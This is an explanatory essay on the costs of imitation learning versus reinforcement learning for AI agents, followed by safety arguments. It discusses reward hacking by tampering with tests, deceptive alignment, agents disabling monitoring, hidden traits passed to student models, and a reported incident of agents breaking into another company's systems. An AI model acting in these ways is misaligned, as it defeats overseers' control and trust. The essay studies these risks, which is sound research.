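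RL can also worsen anything the reward doesn't measure. Sorokin and colleagues rewarded their agents for progress in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. After RL, 72% of the agent's responses to a fixed set of prompts repeated the label that introduces an action, which never happened after imitation alone. The rate fell to 3% when they kept training on the expert's language and penalized drift from the imitation policy, though that agent had also trained for only about half as long. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly lowered performance.

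In the summer of 2026, two leading developers paused some of their RL over safety concerns. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had put a two-week pause on RL meant to prepare its latest models for release, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

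## What do expert demonstrations cost compared with rewards?

With demonstrations, most of the money goes on doing the task. Suppose a demonstrator costs $w$ an hour and takes $h$ hours, checking a recording costs $q$, and a share $s$ of the recordings pass the check. Then $n$ usable demonstrations cost

$$C_{\text{demo}} = \frac{n\,(wh+q)}{s}.$$

With rewards, a lot of the money goes before training starts. Someone has to build an environment for the agent to practise in and a grader to score the result, then repair the grader when agents cheat it or when it rejects good work. If all of this costs $F$, and running and grading one attempt costs $c$, then $N$ attempts bring the total to

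$$C_{\text{reward}} = F + Nc.$$

The expert work needed for each usable demonstration can grow faster than the length of the task. Suppose an expert has a 2% chance per hour of making an error that spoils the recording. About 85% of eight-hour recordings are usable, so each usable one takes 9.4 hours of work. For a forty-hour task, only 45% are usable, so each usable one takes about 90 hours. A task five times as long therefore takes more than nine times the work, unless the developer can save the good parts of spoiled recordings.

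### Paying people to demonstrate

For their Minecraft agent, Baker and colleagues hired contractors through a freelancing site at \$20 an hour. They used about 4,500 hours of play for their published results, which cost around \$90,000. They spent about \$160,000 in total, more than 40% of it on recordings they didn't use, because bugs in the recording software spoiled some of the data and they gave up on some ideas.

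Baker and colleagues saved far more by having a network work out the keypresses in online videos. Paying people \$20 an hour to record 70,000 hours of play would have cost \$1.4 million. The recordings that trained the labelling network cost about \$40,000, and Baker and colleagues estimate that \$2,000 worth would have been enough for most of their results. Paying people was no longer the main expense, because cloning the videos took nine days on 720 processors, or about 155,000 processor-hours. Even at \$1 per processor-hour, that is nearly four times the cost of the recordings.

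The computer-use demonstrations in AgentNet were cheaper still. Wang and colleagues paid about \$20,000 for 22,000 tasks, or 91 cents each. People completed roughly ten tasks an hour, so the cost was about \$9 an hour. Having a model write out the reasoning behind each person's actions added 60 cents per task, and the whole dataset cost about \$32,000. The dataset still took 634 part-time contributors six months to produce.

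These prices are low partly because the tasks took about six minutes each, and few required professional knowledge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that contributors didn't always know the most efficient method, such as a keyboard shortcut or a short script. At the same hourly rate, an eight-hour demonstration would cost about \$73, but someone who can do eight hours of legal or financial work well normally charges much more.

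A company can also record work that it already pays for. *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in April, citing Reuters, that Meta was installing software on its US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. A spokesman quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* said that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers.

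Recording employees during their ordinary work removes most of the $wh$ term, but the recordings still have to be checked. AgentNet's contributors wrote down the goal of each task and could review a recording before uploading it. A model and human reviewers then looked for private information. Recordings of ordinary office work probably need similar checks, plus some way to tell what the employee was trying to do.

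### Generating demonstrations with a model

A language-model teacher makes demonstrations much cheaper. Shen and colleagues estimate that a *SWE-smith* trajectory costs 52 cents when the teacher is Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| | Cost per trajectory |
|---|---|
| Rereading the history at every step | 22 cents |
| Reading new tool outputs | 7 cents |
| Writing thoughts and actions | 12 cents |
| Creating the issue | 5 cents |
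| Training the student on the trajectory | 6 cents |

The largest item, 22 cents, is for text the model rereads, because the program sends it the entire history again at each of about 35 steps. That figure already includes the discount providers give for text the model has recently processed, which in this case costs a tenth of the normal price. If every step adds the same amount of text, the total reread grows with the square of the number of steps, so twice as many steps would raise the 22 cents to nearly 90.

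Shen and colleagues used the open model GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher and put the cost at 9 cents per trajectory through a paid service and 19 cents on rented processors. Computer-use trajectories cost more. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) cites a cost of about \$5,700 for the 10,400 web trajectories in the AgentTrek dataset, or 55 cents each. Hu and colleagues used a stronger teacher when their own model couldn't recover from a desktop error, and they budgeted \$1.41 for each of the teacher's attempts.

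### Where the figure of 26 times cheaper comes from

Shen and colleagues report that RL costs 26 times as much as their imitation method, SERA, for equal performance. Their RL example is SkyRL-Agent, which resolved 39.4% of SWE-bench Verified after 4,601 hours of training on H100 processors. At their price of \$2 an hour, that training cost \$9,202.

For the imitation side, they trained students on between 400 and 16,000 trajectories and fitted a curve to the results,

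$$y = c - a x^{-b},$$

where $y$ is the resolve rate, $x$ is the cost of generating the data and training on it, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The curve reaches 39.4% at \$352, and 9,202 divided by 352 is about 26. Both agents started from Qwen3-32B, and the comparison uses the same context window at test time.

The exact ratio depends heavily on the fitted curve, because scores rise slowly in this range. The first three columns below are measured results, averaged over three training runs, and the last divides SkyRL-Agent's cost by the student's:

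| Trajectories | Resolve rate | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 38.9% | \$280 | 33 |
| 3,000 | 39.7% | \$560 | 16 |
| 4,200 | 41.8% | \$784 | 12 |

The first two scores differ by less than the variation between training runs, yet the ratio halves. The ratio also depends on which RL agent is used for comparison. DeepSWE took 9,180 processor-hours, or \$18,360, and resolved 42.2%. Shen and colleagues estimate that SERA cost about \$2,000 in total, and calculate that it matched DeepSWE at 9.6 times lower cost. All of these ratios favour imitation, but a range of ten to thirty times describes the evidence better than the single figure of 26.

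None of the ratios includes the cost of training the teacher, which probably learned part of its skill through RL. Leaving that cost out is reasonable for a university group that can download GLM-4.5-Air for free, but not for a company that has to create the strongest model itself, because the teacher is then the main expense. The comparison also leaves out wages, and including them would probably favour imitation. Shen and colleagues had a team of five, while they count an average of 12 or more authors on recent papers about RL for coding agents.

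Imitation also becomes more expensive as the student improves. In the same experiments, the first \$65 of extra data raised the resolve rate by 2.9 points, from 33.5% to 36.4%. Near the end, a gain of 2.6 points cost about \$1,600.

### What environments, graders and attempts cost

For a 2026 post on Epoch AI's site, Barber and Denain collected information from 18 people at AI developers and companies that build RL environments. A single task with its grader usually cost \$200 to \$2,000, and in rare cases \$20,000. The software that the tasks run in costs extra. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts a copy of a website at about \$20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a price of about \$300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Such a copy can support hundreds of tasks, so its cost per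 task may be modest. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much.

Part of the cost of rewards is making the grader hard to exploit. One founder told Barber and Denain that "it takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking". Graders can also reject correct solutions, as some of the tests in SWE-bench Verified do. To confirm that a very hard task is possible, the developer may have to pay a second person to solve it without seeing the answer, and that solution is itself a demonstration.

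Then the agent has to practise. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume attempts of 500,000 tokens, a price of \$15 per million tokens and 64 attempts per task:

$$0.5 \times 15 \times 64 = 480 \text{ dollars}.$$

If a developer uses the task in five training runs, the compute comes to \$2,400. Erdil and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to save money on the task itself, but they have an interest in that conclusion because they work for Mechanize, which sells such tasks. The length of 500,000 tokens was also a forecast, and at the 100,000 tokens they considered typical in August 2025, one run costs \$96. They used the public price of Grok 4, which is what the developer could earn by selling the compute, not what it costs to provide.

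The cost depends heavily on the number of attempts. At the same price per attempt, the four attempts per issue in *SWE-Master* would cost \$30. But small groups of attempts waste more computation on hard tasks. If an agent succeeds 2% of the time, a group of 64 attempts has no success to learn from 27% of the time, while a group of four has none 92% of the time. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the agent solves it about 70% of the time.

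Grading each attempt may cost little if a program can do it. When a model has to grade, the cost adds up. Hu and colleagues paid about \$120 to have a model judge 184 desktop attempts, or 65 cents each, compared with \$1.41 to run one attempt with Claude Opus 4.8. Judging took more than half of their \$16,500 budget for paid models. (Some of the figures in that budget are estimates.)

Human labelling is even more expensive. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates the cost of labelling agent runs by hand at an assumed \$20 an hour. Labelling took 27.5 minutes per run for one dataset, or \$9.20, and the estimate for another is \$38.

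RL isn't always this expensive. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* describes MAGE, a method that generates practice episodes in one application and then optimises the agent's policy. Per application, this took an average of 46.6 hours on three H100 processors and \$38 in fees for other models. At \$2 per processor-hour, the total is about \$320, with no human demonstrations.

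The largest developers spend far more on computing than on RL environments. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than \$1 billion on RL environments over a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about \$19 billion on research computing in 2026.

### When judging costs less than showing

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Anyone can recognise a backflip, but demonstrating one would have been hard, because a person would have had to choose the forces on the robot's joints many times per second.

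They showed a person pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which looked more like a backflip. A network learned to predict rewards that would explain the answers. If the rewards it predicts add up to $R_1$ over the first clip and $R_2$ over the second, the model of the person's choice is

$$P(\text{first clip preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

With totals of 3 and 1, for example, the person should prefer the first clip 88% of the time. The robot then trained with RL on the predicted rewards while the person kept comparing new clips.

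The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time, which would cost under \$20 at the Minecraft contractors' rate. The cost was so low because each comparison took only a few seconds and the learned reward could score all the practice that nobody watched. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. Scoring everything by hand would have been far too expensive, since RL needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

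The person making the comparisons has to stay available. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

For professional work, how much time experts save by judging results instead of giving demonstrations depends on how long it takes to recognise a good result. An expert might see in ten minutes that a spreadsheet doesn't balance. But finding a wrong assumption in a long legal opinion could take most of the time needed to write one. In that case, 900 comparisons would take longer than 900 demonstrations, because each comparison requires reading two opinions.

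### When showing costs less than judging

Some work is easy for an expert to do but hard to score. Two code changes can pass the same tests even though one is much easier to maintain. A customer-service manager may write good replies to angry customers without being able to state a rule that a program could apply for scoring them. A model could grade the replies instead, but that risks reward hacking.

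Barber and Denain report that fine-tuning is more practical when good trajectories are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. A founder told them that developers who trail the leaders tend to prefer fine-tuning because large-scale RL is hard to get working.

Sometimes a result would be easy to score, but there is no environment to score it in. Ludwig and colleagues gathered about 180,000 software tasks, and only 13,500 (7.5%) came with an environment in which the tests would run. Their teacher demonstrated most of the other tasks without running code, and these demonstrations used 40% fewer tokens than those in which it ran code.

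### An eight-hour task

Suppose a bank wants an agent to value companies from their accounts, a task that takes an analyst eight hours. The bank can buy 1,000 demonstrations, or it can build one grader and let the agent practise.

Each recording takes \$800 of an analyst's time, at \$100 an hour, and a colleague spends another hour checking it, which costs \$100. One recording in five fails the check, and the bank replaces it. A usable demonstration therefore costs (\$800 + \$100)/0.8, or \$1,125, and 1,000 of them cost \$1,125,000.

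For rewards, the bank pays \$300,000 for a copy of its office software, like the price mentioned for Slack. It then pays \$1,000 for each of 200 versions of the task, which the same grader can score, and sets aside \$100,000 for repairs. The fixed cost is \$600,000. Each attempt costs \$8, which is roughly the \$7.50 of Erdil and colleagues plus Hu and colleagues' 65 cents for a judge. The two options cost the same when the number of attempts is

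$$N^* = \frac{1{,}125{,}000 - 600{,}000}{8} \approx 65{,}600.$$

That is about 330 attempts at each version of the task. If the agent learns what it needs in fewer attempts, rewards are cheaper. The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change | 1,000 demonstrations | Fixed cost of rewards | Attempts at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | \$1,125,000 | \$600,000 | 65,600 |
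| Analysts cost \$200 an hour | \$2,250,000 | \$600,000 | 206,000 |
| Analysts cost \$50 an hour | \$562,500 | \$600,000 | none |
| Software and tasks are exclusive, at four times the price | \$1,125,000 | \$2,100,000 | none |
| An attempt costs \$2 | \$1,125,000 | \$600,000 | 262,500 |
| An analyst spends half an hour grading each attempt | \$1,125,000 | \$600,000 | 9,100 |

In the rows marked "none", the demonstrations cost less than the bank would pay for rewards before the first attempt.

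A budget of 65,600 attempts isn't especially large. Golubev and colleagues' coding agent made about 72,000 attempts just to collect successes to copy, before RL began. The calculation compares only costs. Nobody knows whether 1,000 demonstrations and 65,600 attempts would produce equally good analysts, and RL could produce a better one or none. If the agent never succeeds at the start, the bank would pay for the attempts and the agent would learn nothing from them.

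Buying a few demonstrations first reduces that risk. Fifty of them would cost \$56,250 and lower the break-even point only to 58,600 attempts. They would also show that the tasks are possible and give the bank some correct answers to test the grader with.

Demonstrations can cost less than rewards, however, if another model can already do the task some of the time. Suppose it succeeds on a quarter of its attempts, each attempt costs \$7.50, and an analyst spends half an hour checking each one. A usable demonstration then costs \$230. Even if the bank has to buy the \$300,000 copy of its software for that model to work in, 1,000 demonstrations come to \$530,000, which is less than just the fixed cost of rewards.

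## Does copying a far-sighted expert yield a short-sighted system?

Some AI safety researchers favour imitation because an agent trained on rewards may learn to earn them in ways nobody wanted, including through schemes that take many steps. An agent trained only to resemble an expert gains nothing from such schemes during training. Researchers disagree about how much this guarantees once the agent is deployed, and the answer depends partly on who the expert was.

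### The case for safety

Suppose a coding agent could edit the test file at step 5 so that the tests are more likely to pass at step 40. An honest attempt earns the reward 20% of the time and a tampered one 90% of the time. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.2(1-p) + 0.9p = 0.2 + 0.7p,$$

so RL pushes $p$ towards 1. Behaviour cloning compares the agent with an expert, who tampers with probability $q$. The expected loss at step 5 is then

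$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. The success rates don't appear in it. If the expert never tampers, $q$ is 0 and training pushes $p$ towards 0, however profitable tampering would have been.

Leike and colleagues argued in 2018 that an agent imitating aligned human behaviour well enough should itself be aligned, meaning it acts as its user intends. They also discussed RL agents that maximise only the present step's reward. Such agents have no incentive to accept a lower reward now for a higher one later, so they may be less prone to problems such as disabling their own supervision.

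They cautioned that a person's actions may reveal little of the thinking behind them, and that an imitator has to keep behaving well in situations its demonstrators never faced. They also doubted that imitation would stay competitive in the long run, but thought that imitating agents might serve as research assistants for work on safer methods.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the stronger claim that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept human extinction. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, while an advanced imitator should be a good one. They want regulators to restrict agents that plan over the long term to maximise reward,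 and to treat imitators more leniently.

The claim covers only extinction, not lesser harms. People lie and commit fraud, and a faithful imitator would do so about as often as its demonstrators in similar situations. The argument also assumes good imitation, and a student that drifts into unfamiliar situations may do things no expert would. But taking control of humanity would require a long series of competent steps towards one goal, which random copying errors are unlikely to produce.

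### Imitating a group of people

A model that imitates one person would be of limited use for problems that nobody can solve. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) analyses a way around this limit called *imitative amplification*. A person answers questions with help from a model, and the model learns to imitate the answers that the two produce together. The person then works with the improved model, and the process repeats.

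Suppose the first model answers like one person working alone, and each later model perfectly copies a person who asks the previous model three sub-questions. The second model then does the work of 4 people, and the next three do the work of 13, 40 and 121. In the limit, the model imitates an endless tree of people consulting one another. Proponents hope this tree would be both safe and very capable, because all the thinking in it comes from people the developer can choose and instruct.

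Copying errors could spoil this. If each of the 121 contributions has a 1% chance of being wrong, and one wrong contribution makes the answer wrong, only about 30% of answers will be correct.

Hubinger calls a model myopic if it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the tree of people would answer, and non-myopic if it chooses by consequences. Myopia is a property of the model's internal computation, so a myopic training signal, such as resemblance, doesn't guarantee it. A non-myopic model might, for example, give simpler and less useful answers because they make the person consulting it easier to predict. Hubinger therefore wants a person, helped by an earlier version of the model, to inspect the model being trained.

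He hopes that myopia rules out deception and is easier to verify than the absence of deception. He also acknowledges that a deceptive model might be able to hide from an inspector more capable than it is.

### Whether copying a planner produces a planner

David Krueger, who co-wrote Leike's 2018 paper, raised a doubt the following year in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. People make decisions partly by planning, so a competent imitator should learn something close to their planning process. It probably won't learn that process exactly, and a slightly different planner could have dangerous aims. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the imitator learns to plan the same way without that limit.

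Cohen and Hutter reply that the two kinds of planning are easy to tell apart, because an unlimited planner would seize control of everything it could to secure its goal, and no person has ever behaved that way in any context. They also argue that a learner has to explain all of its data, and that the rule "act like a person, except in these few situations, where you should act optimally" is more cumbersome than "act like a person".

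The data can settle this only if they include situations where the two planners would act differently. Suppose that happens at one step in a thousand. Then 10,000 trajectories of 50 steps contain about 500 such steps, and a model that gives the expert's action a probability of 1% at each of them adds about 2,300 to its total loss, which training would correct. But suppose the planners differ only when the agent has a chance to switch off its own monitoring, and no demonstrator ever had that chance. Then both have the same loss, and which one training produces depends on the learner's inductive bias. The robot learner of Simchowitz and colleagues had the same problem with two systems that looked identical in the demonstrations.

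Cohen and Hutter's reply works well against a planner with no limits, because such a planner would probably act strangely in ordinary situations too, but less well against one that plans only somewhat further ahead than people do. Krueger was uncertain how serious the problem is. He noted that the approximation might be good enough, that its mistakes might be fairly harmless, and that developers could restrict training to models that can't plan in this way.

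### A planner hidden inside the imitator

Cohen and Hutter answer two other objections, both about a part of the network with aims of its own. One, which they attribute to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a system able to simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must contain a part that can do such reasoning. That part might then discover that gaining control over people is the best way to reach its goal.

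They reply that a planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. If it plans how to manufacture computers by sending emails, no computers appear until someone sends the emails. The imitator uses the plan only to predict what a person would do.

This reply must be adjusted for an agent, because the program around the model does carry out the predicted action. If the model predicts that the expert would send an email, the program sends it. The protection therefore has to come from the content of the plan, because the routine helps prediction only when it plans as the expert would.

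The other objection is known as *deceptive alignment*. Suppose the network contains a subagent that has its own goal and understands that training will change it if it behaves differently from the expert. It imitates the expert throughout training, then pursues its own goal once the developer deploys the system. Its training loss would look just like an honest imitator's. Cohen and Hutter adapted this argument from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others, and say the examples in that paper concern RL agents, not imitators.

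Their first reply is that training doesn't favor a subagent with these beliefs. Training keeps a subagent only if it helps the network predict the expert's next action, and a subagent can do that without knowing that the world will still exist after the next update. This reply seems weaker for language models, whose training data includes a good deal about how developers train and deploy them, though a model could have this information without using it to protect a goal.

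Their second reply is that training would gradually remove the subagent. To imitate well, the network must also contain a part that computes what the expert would do. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve that part's output every time, which requires no intelligence. Updates would tend to replace the subagent with something constant, or reuse its weights for better predictions. Cohen and Hutter don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. If the two parts share weights, for example, updates can't remove the subagent so cleanly.

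### When the supervisor does the looking ahead

Some safety proposals, including MONA, have a supervisor rate each action instead of demonstrating it. Critics point out that this only moves the foresight to the supervisor, and that the agent may have to learn it anyway.

Let $M(s,a)$ be the supervisor's approval of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the state that follows. From these ratings, one can construct a reward

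$$R(s,a) = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

An ordinary RL agent that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards values each action at exactly $M(s,a)$, so it prefers the same actions as a short-sighted agent trained on the approval itself. If the supervisor rates actions by their expected consequences, both agents benefit from predicting those consequences. A short-sighted training objective is therefore not a strong reason to expect the model's thinking to be short-sighted.

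Defenders of myopic training mostly accept this but argue that it has a different benefit. In practice, a developer would write a simple reward, such as a point for passing the tests, rather than derive one from careful ratings of every step. That simple reward also rewards tampering with the tests, whereas a supervisor who sees the agent about to edit the test file can disapprove at once. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA to help even when people can't recognise a bad plan. If an early step is useful only for setting up a later trick that the supervisor doesn't know about, the supervisor has no reason to approve the step, and the agent gets no credit for it if the trick succeeds.

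Such a system is only as good as the supervisor's judgement. Leike and colleagues point out that myopic RL leaves the user responsible for avoiding bad long-term consequences and limits the agent's ingenuity.

With pure imitation, the student also can't do better in training by impressing or misleading a judge, because nobody rates its own actions. The expert uses foresight to choose actions, and the student copies those choices. But if the expert would deceive someone in certain circumstances, a faithful copy would do the same.

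### Planning inside a next-token predictor

Pre-caching, in which a transformer prepares early for later predictions, is one way that training on separate tokens can still produce foresight. Write $\theta_i$ for the weights as the network uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$. Wu and colleagues split the gradient of the total loss into

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j.$$

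The terms with $j = i$ improve the present prediction, and those with $j > i$ allow pre-caching. A transformer could also help its later predictions without pre-caching, if the information most useful now happens to be useful later too. Wu and colleagues call this explanation *breadcrumbs*.

To tell the two apart in ordinary text, they trained GPT-2 networks from scratch on passages of 64 tokens, with and without the terms for $j > i$:

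| Network | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Without the terms for later losses | 3.40 |
| Unable to look at any earlier position | 5.33 |

Looking back at earlier text lowered the ordinary network's loss by 2.05. It lowered the loss of the network trained without the later terms by 1.93, about 94% as much, so breadcrumbs explain most of the benefit. This second network did slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where it could devote all of its computation to the next token, but did worse after that.

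The larger models, which did more pre-caching, also trained on passages of only 64 tokens. An agent's history can run to tens of thousands of tokens, which gives it far more opportunity to prepare for later steps, so we can infer little from these experiments about how much today's agents pre-cache.

Pre-caching doesn't by itself undermine the safety case, because the student still can't change the training text to make it easier to predict. It does make Hubinger's inspection harder. Finding that a model represents step 40 while it acts at step 5 wouldn't show that it is non-myopic in his sense, because a model needs such representations to predict a planner's actions. The inspector would have to find out what the model uses them for.

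Wu and colleagues suggest that networks trained without the later terms might be easier to interpret, since everything they compute at a position helps predict the next token. But such a network might still represent a long-term plan if the expert's next action depended on one.

### When the expert learned from rewards

Most of the coding students described earlier copied language models, not people, and most of the recent teachers had probably been trained partly with outcome rewards. Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on what people are like, so it doesn't apply to these students. A perfect copy of such a teacher would presumably be no more dangerous than the teacher. But Cohen and Hutter think sufficiently capable agents that plan over the long term to maximise reward are a serious danger, so it would not be very reassuring to know that a student resembled one.

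In the tampering example, RL pushes the agent's $p$ towards 1. If that agent becomes a teacher, its $p$ becomes the student's target $q$, and behaviour cloning trains the student to tamper even though the student never receives a reward. Keeping only the attempts that pass the tests makes this worse. If a teacher tampers in 50 of 100 attempts, and 45 of the tampered attempts and 10 of the honest ones pass, then tampering makes up 82% of the data that the student copies.

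Developers can remove shortcuts they know about, as Tao and colleagues did with the version history. Other effects of reward may be harder to find. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes RL in an environment built to encourage reward hacking, with four or five runs per condition. It replicated an earlier finding that, without countermeasures, learning to hack makes models more misaligned on separate tests. One of its tests measured whether the models would disrupt monitoring.

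Making the environment harder to exploit reduced the effect, as did *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions present the hack as acceptable. Fine-tuning the model beforehand on artificial documents meant to change its beliefs about hacking didn't work, although the model behaved as if it had adopted the intended belief. These experiments concern RL itself, so they are evidence of what a teacher can pick up. Whether a student would inherit the effect depends on what the teacher's outputs transmit.

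Some agents learn from both people and models. In the computer-use data of Wang and colleagues, people supplied the recorded actions and a model added the reasoning, so the argument about imitating people applies only to the actions.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in its outputs. This is called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes the standard design. A hidden instruction makes the teacher prefer something, such as owls, and the teacher then writes sequences of whole numbers. The researchers remove the instruction and any recognisable clues before fine-tuning a student on the sequences. The student can come to prefer owls too.

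The paper's explanation is statistical. The instruction makes some number sequences slightly more probable. A single sequence reveals almost nothing about the instruction, but over many examples these small differences push the student in the same direction.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect this when student and teacher begin as the same model. Suppose earlier training moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$ from the shared starting point. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on the number sequences respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

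$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Whatever the data are about, the student never moves against the direction of the teacher's earlier training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a theorem of this kind, in which a small enough imitation step from a shared start can't make the student worse by the teacher's own loss. The movement could still be too small to matter. According to *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the effect on ordinary questions depends on how strongly training on the unrelated data changes the answers to those questions through shared weights.

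Some students start from the same initial weights as their teacher, as in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* and in agents that copy their own successful attempts. But a Qwen student that copies Claude starts from different weights, so the derivation doesn't apply to it.

In practice, transfer between different models is much weaker, as *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* reports, but it can still happen. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a Qwen model generated data under a hidden instruction saying it was another model, such as GPT. A Gemma model, from a different company, then trained on that data with all names and aliases removed. The controls were Gemma students trained on data from a Qwen model without the instruction. For all five identities tested, the assigned identity became the student's top-ranked one. For instance,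 the student ranked GPT first after training on 100,000 examples from the supposed GPT. Preferences for animals and plants transferred less clearly, though they also grew stronger with more data.

Checking that answers are correct may not remove such traits either. *Imprinting* (2026) studies students that learn from a teacher in another model family, where the teachers differ in how they weigh safety against practicality. The students' behaviour could still shift when they trained only on correct answers to matched tasks. The paper also cites others' work showing transfer through agent trajectories.

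A developer who tests for one trait might miss a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours, among other traits, and found that a teacher's preference often made the student favour similar options as well.

Copying a trait through several models weakens it but may not erase it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed one harmless trait through ten rounds in which each student became the next teacher. The trait dropped sharply in the first round, then faded slowly. The extrapolated signal, measured by a classifier on the model's internal state, is still 51% of the original after 30 rounds and 45% after 100. A trait could also remain inside a student without showing in its behaviour. The experiment covers a single trait in a 7-billion-parameter model, and every student started from the same base model, which favours transfer.

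In most of these experiments, the teacher got its trait from an instruction or fine-tuning, and many of the traits were harmless, such as a favourite colour. So the experiments don't show how strongly a habit learned through RL on fifty-step tasks would transfer. A developer could test this by recording the same teacher before and after RL, filtering both sets of trajectories in the same way, and training one student on each set. If the students behaved differently on unrelated tests, the teacher's rewards would be the likely cause.
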